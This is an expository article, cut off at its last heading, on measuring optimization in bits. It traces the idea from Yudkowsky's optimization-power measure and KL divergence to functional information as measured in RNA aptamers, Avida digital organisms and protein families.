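# Measuring how strongly an AI system optimizes by how improbable its results are

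## What it means to measure optimization by improbability

AI researchers and some biologists use "optimization" broadly to mean any process that pushes results toward the top of some ranking. Natural selection does this to organisms, and a training algorithm does it to a neural network. The two have almost no mechanisms in common, so comparing their parts reveals little about which optimizes more strongly. Their results can be compared by how rarely an unguided process would do as well, with rarer results showing stronger optimization.

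Biologists call one version of this quantity functional information. Hazen and colleagues applied it to RNA molecules and small self-copying computer programs in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* (2007). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed a nearly identical quantity in *Optimization* (2008) and *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Both quantities are measured in bits, and they increase by one bit each time the chance of doing as well without guidance halves.

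### Four choices behind every number

For example, a program might open a safe by entering the right four-digit code. An analyst has to settle four things to say how improbable that result was.

The configuration space is the set of all possibilities being compared. There are 10,000 four-digit codes, so a random guess has a one-in-10,000 chance of being right. If the keypad also has letters and the analyst counts every four-character string, the space grows to about 1.7 million and the same success looks about 168 times less likely.

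The baseline distribution gives the probability of each possibility without the optimization being studied. If the baseline is random key presses, every code for a safe is equally likely. If the baseline is a burglar's guesses, 1234 will come up early. When the code is 1234 and one burglar in sixteen tries it first, opening the safe on the first attempt is not very improbable.

The analyst also needs a ranking of the possible results, or a score that implies one. An owner who has forgotten the code cares only whether the door opens, but a locksmith testing a code-guessing program might score each attempt by the number of correct digits. Finally, the analyst needs the level reached, which is where the system's result falls on the ranking. On the locksmith's scoring, 37 of the 10,000 codes have at least three correct digits (the right code and the 36 that differ from it in one place). A program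 that reaches this level has done as well as a random guess would about once in 270 tries.

With those four things settled, the general formula is

bits = −log₂ P(score ≥ s)

where s is the level reached and P is the probability under the baseline distribution. To apply it, one adds up the baseline probabilities of all the possibilities that rank at least as high as the actual result, then works out how many halvings lead from 1 down to that total. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, write Yudkowsky's measure in this way. Counting the possibilities that do at least as well and dividing by the number of all possibilities is the special case in which the baseline makes them all equally likely. The version with probabilities also covers infinite spaces, where a simple count is no help. Neither version needs more than a preference ordering, which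 is a ranking of outcomes from worse to better with no statement of how much better.

Their example has eight outcomes. Suppose all eight are equally likely under the baseline and a system achieves the second best. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the baseline probability of doing at least that well is 1/4, and the system's optimization measures −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits. The best outcome would measure 3 bits and the fourth best 1 bit. The worst measures 0 bits because every outcome is at least as good as the worst.

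Now keep the outcomes, the ranking and the result, and change only the baseline distribution.

| Baseline distribution | Chance of the best | Chance of the second best | Chance of doing at least as well | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight equally likely | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 2 |
| Good outcomes rare | 1/64 | 1/64 | 1/32 | 5 |
| Good outcomes common | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

The other six outcomes split the remaining probability, and how they split it makes no difference. The system does the same thing in all three rows, but its score ranges from 1 bit to 5 bits.

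One reader who replied to MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel thought that this sensitivity undermined the project, and that finding the right baseline was "the entire problem". For example, getting a taco is easier in Berkeley than in a desert. A baseline that reflects this difference must already contain a good account of what makes some things harder than others, which is close to what the measure was supposed to supply. The objection seems right that the main difficulty is finding the baseline. The numbers still have meaning, since 5 bits against a stated baseline is a definite claim. But scores that rest on different baselines can't be used to compare two systems unless someone first shows that the baselines are comparable.

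### Reading the number as surprise

Yudkowsky also interprets the figure as how surprising the result would be to someone who believed that no optimizer was at work. Statisticians can measure surprise the same way, starting from a p-value, which is the probability of getting a test result at least as extreme as the actual one if a hypothesis and all its background assumptions are true. Rafi and Greenland (2020), in *Semantic and cognitive tools to aid statistical science*, recommend converting p-values into bits with the same negative logarithm and thinking of the number of bits as a number of heads in a row from a fair coin. The usual threshold of 0.05 comes to 4.3 bits, so a result that just passes it is barely more surprising than four heads in four tosses.

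Small optimization scores should be discounted in the same way. A random draw from the eight outcomes scores about 1.1 bits on average, and for a finely graded ranking with very many outcomes the average is 1.44 bits. A single 2-bit result is therefore very weak evidence of optimization.

A large score does not by itself show that an optimizer was present. Rafi and Greenland note that a small p-value counts against the hypothesis and its background assumptions together, without showing which is wrong. Likewise, a 30-bit result may mean that a strong optimizer was present, or that the analyst badly misjudged what happens without one. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* raised another problem that also affects p-values. Suppose that any optimizer worth considering would reach at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result is then evidence that there was no optimizer, even though chance does that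 well only once in 1,024 tries. Inferring an optimizer from a score therefore requires some idea of how well both the optimizer and chance would have done.

### Bits, nats, entropy and KL divergence

The logarithm comes from information theory, the mathematical study of communication. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, chose a logarithmic measure partly because it fits practical quantities. For example, adding a two-position switch to a device doubles the number of its possible states, and it seems natural to say that the device can store one more unit. Luenberger (2006), in *Information Science*, defines the information in a message of probability p as log(1/p). If a Californian day is sunny with probability 7/8 and cloudy with probability 1/8, a report of cloud carries 3 bits and a report of sun carries 0.19 bits.

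Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the information from independent events adds. Two independent events that each have probability 1/1,000 carry about 10 bits each, and they happen together with probability one in a million, which is about 20 bits. Optimization adds in the same way. A system that achieves a one-in-a-thousand result on each of two tasks scores about 20 bits for the pair, provided the tasks are unrelated under the baseline. Luenberger points out that reports of sunshine and warmth overlap, so adding their separate totals overstates the information they convey together.

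A logarithmic scale also separates probabilities that all look like zero on an ordinary chart. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026), a paper on measuring AI agents in bits, gives the example of a component, such as a tool or a source of reference material, that raises an agent's chance of success from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻¹⁰. The improvement would be invisible on a plot of success rates, because the agent still fails more than 99.9% of the time. By the formula, however, success is a 100-bit event without the component and a 10-bit event with it, so the component is worth 90 bits.

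When success is already common, even a large rise in the success rate amounts to only a few bits or less. The same paper, *Agentic System as Compressor*, describes a repair step, guided by feedback from an automatic checker, that raised success on one task from 68% to 98%. Measured by success probability, that is a gain of about half a bit. The paper also reports that the repair step saves 375 bits per sequence. This figure is several hundred times larger because the paper's main measure is the length of the code needed to specify a whole output with the agent's help, not whether the agent succeeds.

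The logarithm can use any base. Base 2 gives bits. Base e gives nats, which Shannon called natural units and which much of the machine learning literature uses. One bit is about 0.69 nats, so the second best of eight equally likely outcomes scores 2 bits, or about 1.39 nats.

Entropy is the average information of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The Californian weather has 0.54 bits, since it is mostly predictable, and three events with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 have 1.5 bits. The eight equally likely outcomes have 3 bits, which is also the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify one of them. Entropy describes how spread out a distribution is, so a system that always produces the same outcome reduces it to zero, whether that outcome is the best or the worst.

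KL divergence compares two distributions. If P gives the probabilities with the optimizing system present and Q is the baseline distribution, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

with the sum running over all outcomes x. Suppose that a system produces the best of the eight outcomes half the time and the second best the other half. Each of those outcomes has gone from probability 1/8 to 1/2, a fourfold increase, so each logarithm is 2 and the weighted average is 2 bits. KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It also depends on which distribution comes first. Going from a fair coin to the odds of the Californian weather gives 0.46 bits with the weather as P and the coin as Q, and 0.60 bits the other way round.

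Language model researchers often use KL divergence as a proxy for the amount of optimization, since it needs only the two distributions and no ranking of outcomes. But without a ranking, it measures how far a system has changed the odds regardless of whether the change favors better or worse outcomes. A system that reliably produces the worst of the eight outcomes has a KL divergence of 3 bits from the uniform baseline, the same as a system that reliably produces the best. The general formula gives the first system 0 bits and the second 3 bits.

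### Why AI safety researchers want such a measure

Yudkowsky wanted to discuss dangerous AI without first settling what intelligence is. A machine whose outputs lead to the death of everyone on Earth is dangerous whether or not it is "really intelligent", while an AI that can only weakly steer events toward the outcomes it ranks highly can't do much harm or good on a global scale. Yudkowsky also rejected a colleague's suggestion of measuring a system by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth, because these are resources a system uses rather than results it obtains. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel had a more theoretical aim. They hoped that optimization might be measured the way information is. Information was a vague notion before Shannon, but afterwards engineers could measure it on one scale in very different settings.

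A score in bits for a real AI system is useful to safety researchers only if someone can estimate it and it tracks dangerous capability.

Yudkowsky conceded from the start that exact values are out of reach for most real problems, and defended the measure as an ideal for practical methods to approximate. The obvious method is to run the baseline process many times and count how often it does as well. A 10-bit result takes a few thousand runs and a 20-bit result several million, but a 100-bit result takes more than 10³⁰, which is infeasible. Some systems allow a shortcut because they assign an explicit probability to each possible output. In a task of filling in missing parts of proteins, *Agentic System as Compressor* reports that supplying a related protein as a template was worth about 84 bits per sequence. This figure came from a single pass of a model, whereas sampling would have taken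 an enormous number of tries. Such shortcuts require a baseline that someone can write down, and no one can do that for what would have happened in the world without a particular AI.

Even when the score is calculated exactly, there are reasons to doubt that it tracks danger. The reader who gave the taco example also imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world as judged by whoever presses it and one that delivers a taco. Pressing the first scores vastly more bits, although both are equally easy to press, so a high score may reflect a convenient environment more than an able agent. This matters more if the concern is what the agent could do elsewhere than if it is what will happen.

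The number of bits also doesn't track how much a component matters in practice. An agent with the component worth 90 bits still fails 1,023 times out of 1,024. If the task were building a weapon, almost all of the practical danger would come from the last 10 bits, which separate that agent from one that always succeeds.

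## RNA molecules and digital organisms: functional information measured by experiment

Functional information started as a measure for RNA. An RNA molecule is a chain of four kinds of chemical units called nucleotides, written A, C, G and U. Some chains fold into shapes that bind a particular molecule or speed up a reaction. In 2003 the biologist Jack Szostak proposed rating the complexity of such a chain by how rare its ability is among all possible chains. Older measures depended only on the sequence. One of them, algorithmic information, is the length of the shortest program that would print the sequence, so a random chain that does nothing scores close to the maximum for its length.

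Szostak then co-wrote *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* with Patrick Griffin, James Carothers and the mineralogist Robert Hazen, who later helped propose a law of increasing functional information. The paper extends the measure to any system that performs a task to varying degrees.

### The definition and its limits

Suppose a system has N possible configurations, and M(E) of them perform a task to degree E or better. The functional information is then

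I(E) = −log₂ [M(E) / N]

This is the general formula with a uniform baseline distribution. Only the ranking matters, so a chemist can rate an enzyme by how many times faster it makes a reaction, or by the logarithm of that number, and get the same number of bits.

The lowest degree of function scores 0 bits, and a single configuration that beats all the others scores log₂ N. For RNA that is 2 bits per nucleotide, or 200 bits for a chain of 100. If no configuration can perform the task, M is zero and functional information is undefined, however intricate the configurations are. The score also depends on the task, so a ribozyme (an RNA that speeds up a reaction) may score well for one reaction and zero for most others.

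The paper illustrates the formula with a ten-letter message to a fire department about a fire at the corner of Main and Maple Streets. The degree of function is the probability that the department understands and responds. FIREONMAIN and MAPLENMAIN would probably work, and some misspellings might too. Hazen and colleagues guess that about 1,000 of the 26¹⁰ (about 141 trillion) possible strings would bring a quick response to roughly the right place. That comes to 37 bits (the paper gives 36). A rough guess is good enough, because the score would fall by only 3.3 bits if 10,000 strings worked.

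The functional information of a message doesn't necessarily grow with its length. Any string that begins FIREATMAINSTANDMAPLEST should bring the fire engines, whatever letters follow. At least one string in 26²² therefore works at any length beyond those 22 letters, so the functional information of an effective message can't exceed about 103 bits. The theoretical maximum for a string of n letters is 4.7n bits, or 470 bits at 100 letters, but it applies only when exactly one string can perform the task.

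### Counting the programs that work

Researchers can run a computer program to see what it does, whereas nobody knows how many strings would really summon a fire engine. Avida is a software platform for studying evolution, in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. For these experiments, Hazen and colleagues generated programs at random instead of letting them evolve, and recorded what each could do. This shows the baseline directly.

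A typical experiment used 10 million programs, each 100 to 500 instructions long, with the instructions drawn from a set of 26. The tasks were addition, subtraction and logical operations such as "not" and "and". At lengths in the hundreds of instructions, about one random program in 1,000 performed at least one task at least once, so performing any task at all corresponded to only about 10 bits of functional information. Working programs became rarer as the programs got shorter, and the shortest had five instructions.

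The researchers also had to choose how to measure a program's degree of function. They considered how many times it performs one chosen task, how many tasks it performs in total, and how many different tasks it can do. A program that adds fifty times and does nothing else scores high on additions but near the bottom of the working programs on variety. Most of the published results use the count for a single task.

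One of these tasks was NAND, a logical operation that means "not both". Among programs of 300 instructions, functional information mostly rose smoothly as the required number of NAND executions went up from 2 to 48. Programs became abruptly rarer between 48 and 49 executions, and again between 58 and 59. Both drops appeared every time the researchers repeated the experiment. Above 73 executions there were only isolated programs, and their execution counts differed each time.

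Samples of a million programs of each length also showed gaps for addition. The first large gap came at 19 executions for programs of 100 instructions, 39 for 200, 59 for 300 and 69 for 500.

Hazen and colleagues suggest that the programs fall into "islands", each a family of related solutions with its own maximum performance. If one common family can manage at most 48 executions, all its members drop out of the count when the threshold rises to 49. Different families can exist. For example, one known Avida program subtracts in five instructions, and another does it in ten by an unrelated method. The researchers also tried a task with no such families, in which a string of 100 random digits scores one point for each 1 it contains, and found no gaps in its curve.

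That comparison makes it likely that the gaps come from how Avida programs work rather than from the formula, but it doesn't establish that islands cause them. A direct test would sort the programs on either side of a gap by method, and the paper doesn't report one. The gaps mean that each additional execution doesn't add a fixed number of bits. Going from 48 executions to 49 adds noticeably more bits than going from 47 to 48, which adds very few.

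Good programs are also far more common than their length might suggest. Specifying one exact program of 300 instructions would take 1,410 bits, yet researchers found highly functional ones in a sample of 10 million. Carnegie Science's research summary, *Complexity*, describes a further test that helps explain why. The researchers took one highly functional program of 300 instructions and replaced each instruction in turn with each of the 25 alternatives. Most of the 7,500 altered programs worked exactly as well as the original, and a few worked better. A good program therefore has many near-copies that are just as good, and all of them count toward M(E).

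### Why 10 million samples stop near 23 bits

If no programs tie for best in a random sample of n programs, the estimated share that do at least as well as the best one is 1/n, so its estimated functional information is log₂ n. That is 23.3 bits for 10 million programs and 19.9 bits for 1 million, whatever the best program does. The highest value on an Avida plot therefore depends on the sample size as much as on anything about Avida.

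The estimate for the best program is also rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 21 to 29 bits. Lower scores are much more reliable because they are based on more programs. A score of 13 bits, for example, is based on about 1,200 of the 10 million.

A sample with no successes is even less informative because it gives only a lower bound. If none of 10 million programs performs a task, one can be 95% confident that the functional information is above about 21.7 bits. It might be 25 bits, 250 bits, or undefined because no program of that length can do the task. Sampling more programs helps only slowly, and reaching 45 bits would take about 35 trillion of them.

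### How laboratory selection reaches further

Chemists can work with far larger samples because a test tube holds an enormous number of molecules. Carothers and Szostak (2006), in *In Vitro Selection of Functional Oligonucleotides and the Origins of Biochemical Activity*, describe the usual procedure for finding aptamers, which are RNAs that bind a chosen target molecule:

1. Synthesize a pool of random DNA chains, up to about 10¹⁶ different ones, and copy them into RNA.
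2. Pass the RNA through a column that holds the target molecule, and wash away the chains that don't bind.
3. Release the chains that do bind by adding loose target molecules.
4. Copy these chains back into DNA, multiply them, and repeat from the RNA step.

The procedure tests all the molecules at once and makes many copies of any that succeed. A single success can therefore be enough, which is why the size of the pool matters so much. Chizzolini, Passalacqua and colleagues put the number of different starting sequences needed to find highly active RNAs at more than 10¹⁵. Searching inside living cells would be much less powerful, since researchers can get only about 10⁹ different sequences into a culture of the bacterium *E. coli*.

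| Sample | Different configurations | Rarest success that one would expect to find |
|---|---|---|
| Avida programs, addition experiments | 10⁶ | 20 bits |
| Avida programs, typical experiment | 10⁷ | 23 bits |
| RNA sequences in *E. coli* | 10⁹ | 30 bits |
| RNA pool for the GTP experiments below | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 49 bits |
| Largest usual RNA pools | 10¹⁶ | 53 bits |

Selection finds rare molecules, but repeated copying destroys the original proportions that would show how rare they were. Carothers, Goler and colleagues (2010), in *Selecting RNA aptamers for synthetic biology*, searched for RNAs that bind pAF, an amino acid that cells don't use in their proteins. They divided about 3 × 10¹⁴ sequences among four parallel selections. After ten rounds, one sequence accounted for 56% of the molecules they read from the four pools combined. That percentage reflects how well the sequence survived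 selection but doesn't measure its share of the original random pool, so the researchers needed another method to measure rarity.

### The cost of tighter binding

In *Informational Complexity and Functional Activity of RNA Structures* (2004), Carothers, Oestreich and colleagues developed such a method for aptamers that bind GTP, a small molecule found in all cells. An earlier selection had produced 11 structurally different classes of these aptamers. The researchers rated each class by its dissociation constant, which is roughly the concentration of GTP at which half of the RNA molecules have bound one, so lower values mean tighter binding. The constants ranged from about 9 nanomoles per liter for the tightest aptamer to about 8,000 for the weakest, a nearly thousandfold difference.

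To find out how rare a structure is, the researchers make many mutated copies of its sequence, put them through selection again, and check which positions have changed in the survivors. A position that always keeps the same nucleotide needs 2 bits to specify, since only one of the four nucleotides works. A position that can hold either of two nucleotides needs 1 bit, and a position where anything works needs none. Folded RNA also contains stems, in which two stretches of the chain pair up, A with U and G with C. Four of the 16 possible combinations make such a pair, so each pair needs 2 bits. The total number of bits estimates how rare the structure is among random chains.

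The Class I aptamer, a chain of 41 nucleotides, shows how the sum works. *Solution structure of an informationally complex high-affinity RNA aptamer to GTP*, by Carothers, Davis and colleagues, reports its shape and describes which positions can vary.

| Part of the molecule | Bits |
|---|---|
| 11 fixed positions around the GTP | 22 |
| 1 position there that allows two nucleotides | 1 |
| 3 positions there that allow any nucleotide | 0 |
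| 9 ordinary pairs in the stems | 18 |
| 2 irregular pairs at the ends of the stems | 4 |
| 4 positions in the end loop, if any nucleotide works | 0 |
| Total | 45 |

The total agrees with their figure of about 45 bits for this aptamer. At 45 bits, about one random chain in 35 trillion would have the structure. Specifying all 41 nucleotides exactly would take 82 bits.

The 11 classes ranged from 32.5 bits (about one chain in 6 billion) to 67 bits (about one in 10²⁰). On average, binding ten times more tightly required about 10 more bits, which is equivalent to fixing five more nucleotides and makes the structure about 1,000 times rarer. Carothers and colleagues saw a similar relationship in a pair of ribozymes that join RNA chains together.

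The 10-bit figure is uncertain, and the 2010 paper gives it as 10 ± 5. A tenfold improvement makes a structure 32 times rarer at 5 bits and about 33,000 times rarer at 15 bits. The data cover only 11 aptamers, so they support the general trend much better than the exact rate.

The structure of the Class I aptamer suggests that the extra bits help specify nucleotides that stabilize the molecule, because some of its fixed nucleotides never touch the GTP and instead hold the rest of the RNA in shape. Carothers and colleagues compared it with an aptamer for ATP, a similar small molecule. The two bind their targets in much the same way, but the GTP aptamer binds about 80 times more tightly and needs about 10 more bits. They conclude that making the RNA more stable is the simplest way to improve binding. This would also explain why a ribozyme, which has a different function, might need a similar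 number of extra bits to improve.

However, the number of bits depends heavily on the target. In the 2010 experiments, the best aptamer for pAF needed 71.5 bits and had a dissociation constant of 3,600 nanomoles per liter. An aptamer for a larger molecule, a fluorescent dye, needed only 47.5 bits and had a dissociation constant of 85 nanomoles per liter. The dye aptamer binds about 40 times more tightly with 24 fewer bits because the dye is easier for RNA to bind. Carothers and colleagues estimate that an aptamer for an amino acid needs about 40 more bits, on average, than an equally tight aptamer for one of the larger molecules. A high score therefore shows that a result is rare for its task, but not that the molecule works better than one with a lower score on another task.

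### How close these figures are to functional information

One problem with the counting itself is that it isn't obvious how much information a stem contains when its pairs can change together. *RNACompress*, a paper on compressing descriptions of RNA structures, notes that Carothers and colleagues discussed this ambiguity in 2004 and used three complicated methods to handle it. The paper instead measures how far a structure's description can be compressed, and finds the same general link between complexity and tight binding. This supports the trend but can't confirm the number of bits, because compressed length isn't the same as rarity.

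A larger problem is that the method measures how rare one structure is, while functional information counts every chain that does the job at least as well, whatever its structure. Other structures can only add to that count, so the figure for one structure is likely to be higher than the functional information for the task. If 1,000 equally rare structures bound GTP equally well, the functional information would be about 10 bits lower than the figure for any one of them.

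Some evidence suggests that the difference is large. The pool for the GTP experiments contained about 5 × 10¹⁴ sequences, enough to expect structures of up to about 49 bits, yet the selection found some as complex as 67 bits. For each of the tightest-binding and most complex GTP aptamers, the chance of finding that particular structure in the pool was less than 0.35%, according to the 2010 paper. Carothers and Szostak suggest that so many complex structures would work that a few will probably be in the pool, even though any particular one is very unlikely to be. This seems more plausible than repeated luck, though no one has counted those structures.

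The researchers had also built a short stem with a stable loop into half of the chains in the pool, because functional RNAs often contain one. Seven of the 11 aptamers came from this half, including six of the seven with dissociation constants below 300 nanomoles per liter. Carothers and Szostak estimate that the design made highly active aptamers 250 to 1,000 times more likely to appear, which means it supplied 8 to 10 bits of the total. The same aptamer from this half would score that much lower if the baseline distribution were the designed chains instead of fully random ones.

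The number of bits also doesn't measure how many attempts a search needs. A process that builds on partial successes can reach a rare result in far fewer than 2⁴⁵ attempts. *Emergence of ATP- and GTP-Binding Aptamers from Single RNA Sequences* describes experiments that started from single sequences instead of random pools. Repeated rounds of inaccurate copying and selection produced one aptamer for ATP and another for GTP. The GTP aptamer had a dissociation constant of about 500 nanomoles per liter. A high score shows that blind sampling would rarely succeed, but it is a poor guide to how hard the result would be to reach by evolution or any other search that builds on its earlier results.

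### Two requirements that are rarely met

Hazen and colleagues conclude that a rigorous analysis requires knowing every possible configuration of a system and how well each one functions. Their own examples fall short of this. Listing every ten-letter string is easy, but finding out how fire departments would respond to each is hard. A chemist can measure how well any particular RNA binds, but can't do this separately for 10¹⁴ of them. In Avida, specifying any one program and measuring its function are both straightforward, but the number of possible 300-instruction programs has 425 digits, so they can't all be tested.

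Most uses of the measure don't need to meet these requirements in full. A random sample is enough to estimate the share of successful configurations if it contains some successes and someone can recognize them. Researchers can therefore get usable figures of 10 or 15 bits for Avida by sampling a tiny part of its configuration space. When successes are too rare to appear in a sample, researchers need something like the aptamer method, which relies on assumptions about how the parts of a molecule contribute to its function.

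Very small systems come closest to fully meeting the requirements. A pool of 10¹⁵ molecules can contain every possible RNA of up to 24 nucleotides. The review *Fitness Landscapes of Functional RNAs* describes a map of GTP binding that covers every possible sequence for short RNAs. Longer RNAs could reveal more about which structures the task needs, but experiments on them can't cover every sequence.

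Hazen and colleagues point out that researchers can't sample the genomes of living organisms at random, as they can with Avida programs, because evolution explores only a limited part of the possibilities. For natural proteins and genomes, biologists have mostly used entropy-based estimates, which start from the variation among sequences that already work.

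## Protein families, genomes and minerals: related biological measures

Random sampling can't find most natural proteins, because a chain of 100 amino acids, drawn from the usual 20, has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences, and a laboratory can test only a tiny fraction of them. Biologists have, however, collected hundreds or thousands of working versions of many proteins from different species. The entropy-based method compares these versions and treats a position as necessary to the function if they all agree there, and as unimportant if they vary freely.

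### Adding up the variation at each site

The physicist Christoph Adami developed the method with several colleagues. Adami and Cerf, in *Physical Complexity of Symbolic Sequences*, estimate the information in a sequence as its length minus the summed entropy of its sites. In bits, for a sequence of L sites with D possible symbols at each,

C = L log₂ D − Σ H(i)

where H(i) is the entropy of site i among the sequences that work. As with the aptamers, a site that never varies contributes the maximum, here log₂ D bits, and a site where every symbol is equally common contributes nothing.

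A hypothetical RNA of three nucleotides works if the first is G, the second is A or U, and the third is anything. Eight of the 64 possible sequences work, so the functional information is 3 bits. The site entropies are 0, 1 and 2 bits. Subtracting their total from the maximum of 6 bits also gives 3 bits.

The two answers agree because functional information is a difference of entropies. If the working sequences are all equally common, their joint entropy is the logarithm of their number. Subtracting that from the logarithm of the number of possible sequences gives Szostak's formula. Nobody can measure the joint entropy of a long sequence directly, because that would take roughly as many examples as there are possible sequences, but a modest sample is enough to measure the entropy of a single site.

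The shortcut fails when sites depend on each other. Suppose an RNA of two nucleotides works only if they pair, so the working sequences are AU, UA, GC and CG. Four of the 16 possible sequences work, which is 2 bits. But across those four, each site holds every nucleotide equally often, so the shortcut gives 0 bits.

Adami and C G (2021), in *Emergence of functional information from multivariate correlations*, correct for this with an exact expansion of the joint entropy:

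H = Σ H(i) − Σ I(i:j) + Σ I(i:j:k) − …

Here I(i:j) is the entropy that two sites share, which is H(i) + H(j) minus the entropy of the pair. In the example it is 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 bits. The joint entropy is therefore 4 − 2 = 2 bits, and the information is 4 − 2 = 2 bits, the correct value. Later terms correct for dependence among three, four or more sites.

Adami and Cerf used a simpler correction on transfer RNA, a molecule of 76 nucleotides that helps cells build proteins. They compared 32 versions from one bacterium, left out the three nucleotides that match the genetic code, and counted the entropy of each base pair only once. The total entropy was equivalent to 29 of the remaining 73 nucleotides, which leaves 44 nucleotides of information, or 88 bits.

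They warn that the uncorrected sum is neither an upper nor a lower limit. But if the baseline is uniform and the list of working sequences is complete and equally weighted, the sum can be too low but not too high, because site entropies always add up to at least the joint entropy. Overestimates come from incomplete or lopsided samples, which biologists usually have.

### A complete count of self-copying programs

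The right answer is known for some short programs in Avida, a platform for evolving small programs. In *Origin of life in a digital microcosm*, C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017) tested all of the possible eight-instruction programs, about 209 billion, and found 914 that could copy themselves and produce offspring that could also reproduce. No seven-instruction program met this criterion.

With 26 possible instructions at each site, 914 in 26⁸ is one program in 228 million, or 27.8 bits. The paper reports the same amount as 5.9 "mers", where one fully specified instruction counts as 1. *Information-theoretic characterization of the complete genotype-phenotype map…* (C G and Adami, 2021) later did the same for all 5.4 trillion programs of nine instructions. For longer programs, there are only the random samples in *From Entropy to Information* (Adami and LaBar, 2015).

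| Program length | Programs tested | Replicators found | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | all 209 billion | 914 | 27.8 |
| 9 | all 5.4 trillion | 36,171 | 27.2 |
| 15 | 1 billion at random | 58 | 24.0 |
| 30 | 1 billion at random | 106 | 23.2 |
| 100 | 300 million at random | 17 | 24.1 |

Adami and LaBar had also sampled a billion programs of eight instructions before the full count existed. They found six replicators, which gave an estimate of 27.3 bits with a standard error of 0.6. The true value was within that range.

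An estimate based on a single known example would have been far too high. Avida's users already had a hand-written replicator of 15 instructions. If it were the only replicator of that length, the functional information would be 70.5 bits, rather than the 24 bits estimated from the sample, and 1,000 processors each testing a million programs a second would need about 50,000 years to find it.

The number falls at first as programs get longer, because the necessary instructions can sit in more places. Adami and LaBar suggest that it may rise again at 100 instructions because a long random program is more likely to contain something that stops it from copying itself.

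They also changed the baseline distribution. Instead of choosing the 26 instructions with equal probability, they used the frequencies found in the 58 replicators of length 15. A billion programs generated this way included 14,495 replicators, 250 times as many, which lowered the improbability of a replicator of that length from 24 bits to 16. Chemistry doesn't supply the building blocks of life in equal amounts, so a uniform baseline may make the first self-copying molecule look much more or less likely than it was.

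Adami and C G used the complete list of nine-instruction replicators to test the entropy estimates. The estimate that ignores correlations must be below the true 27.2 bits, for the reason given above. They report that including larger groups of sites brings the estimates closer to the true value.

A second test shows how much the correlations matter. Adami and C G scored programs by how typical their instructions were of known replicators, taking the instructions singly, then in pairs, threes and fours. They used the scores to distinguish replicators from programs that fail to replicate but differ from a replicator by only one instruction. The two groups' scores overlapped considerably for single instructions and hardly at all for fours. That result depended on having the full list of replicators. With only 36 known replicators, the scores based on threes and fours distinguished the two groups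 less well than the simpler scores did. The correction for correlations is therefore least reliable where biologists have few sequences.

### Thirty-five protein families

Durston, Chiu and colleagues (2007), in *Measuring the functional sequence complexity of proteins*, applied the site-by-site method to 35 families of proteins and protein parts. Using aligned sequences from Pfam, a public database, they subtracted the entropy at each site from log₂ 20 and added up the results, treating the sites as independent. They call the units "Fits", for functional bits.

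The totals ranged from 46 bits for ankyrin, a repeated segment of 33 amino acids, to 2,416 bits for PB2, an influenza protein of 608 amino acids. Length explains only part of the difference. RecA, with 240 amino acids, scored 832 bits, more than the 688 bits for SecY, which has 342. Durston and colleagues estimate that about 10⁴⁹ sequences would belong to the family of the ribosomal protein S12, or roughly one in 10¹⁰⁸ of the possible sequences of that length. They report 379 bits for S12 in one place in their text and 359 bits in their list of results, but only 359 fits these estimates.

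The site scores seem more useful than the totals. In ubiquitin, a small protein that cells attach to other proteins, six of the seven highest-scoring sites were in the region around a known binding site. Looking for high-scoring sites is a reasonable way to find the important parts of a protein, even if the total is wrong.

The totals depend on a loose definition of function. Durston and colleagues count a sequence as functional if it belongs to the family, without measuring how well it works, and they would not count an unrelated protein that did the same job. The aptamer figures have the same weakness.

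### Survivors are not a random sample

Another objection is that the known sequences descend from common ancestors, so they may agree at a site only because it hasn't had time to change or because the alternatives never arose in any lineage. In either case, the method wrongly treats what was inherited as necessary.

In the three-nucleotide example, suppose that every known sequence descends from GAC and only the last nucleotide has changed, to U in half of them. The site entropies are now 0, 0 and 1, so the estimate is 5 bits. The true value is still 3 bits because eight sequences would work, even though biologists have seen only two.

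In *Evolution of Biological Complexity*, Adami, Ofria and Collier (2000) tracked a population of 100-instruction programs in Avida and estimated the information in them from the variation at each site. Whenever a program gained a helpful mutation, its descendants took over. Sites that had varied freely then looked fixed, because every surviving program had inherited the same instructions there. The estimate rose sharply, then fell back as new mutations accumulated.

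The complete count of eight-instruction replicators suggests how large the error can get. The 914 programs form 41 separate clusters, and 20 of these contain a single program. If a population started from one of those 20 and could change only one instruction at a time, all its survivors would be identical, so the site method would give the maximum of 37.6 bits, almost 10 bits too high. Most replicators are in large clusters, where the error would be smaller.

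Ancestry may also have inflated some of the protein figures. The three families with the most bits per site are all viral: PB2 from influenza, and VPR and Vif from HIV and its relatives. PB2 averages 4.0 bits per site out of a possible 4.3. Viruses collected during outbreaks are often close relatives, so some of the similarity between their sequences probably reflects recent shared descent. A participant in *Functional Information (again)*, a discussion on the Peaceful Science forum, adds that proteins which evolve together come to depend on each other. Their sequences may then barely change, even if many different sequences could have performed the same function.

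One remedy is to make the mutants instead of waiting for them to evolve. Adami, Ofria and Collier also replaced each instruction of a program in turn and checked which replacements were harmful, much as Carothers and colleagues did with mutated aptamers. This removes the effect of ancestry among sequences close to the starting one, but it can't reveal working sequences that are far away.

The two main errors in the protein figures therefore have opposite effects. Ignoring correlations underestimates the functional information, and relying on related sequences overestimates it. Nobody has a complete count for a natural protein that would show which error is larger.

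Estimates for whole genomes are rougher still. Adami and LaBar put the human genome at about half a billion bits, counting 8% of its roughly 3 billion positions as functional and allowing 2 bits for each. They call this an upper limit because some functional positions can vary. The figure also holds only for a particular environment. Adami and colleagues estimate that *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that causes a pneumonia-like disease, has somewhat under a million base pairs of information in the nasal passages and close to none in most other places, because it can't survive there.

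### Why a large number is not evidence of design

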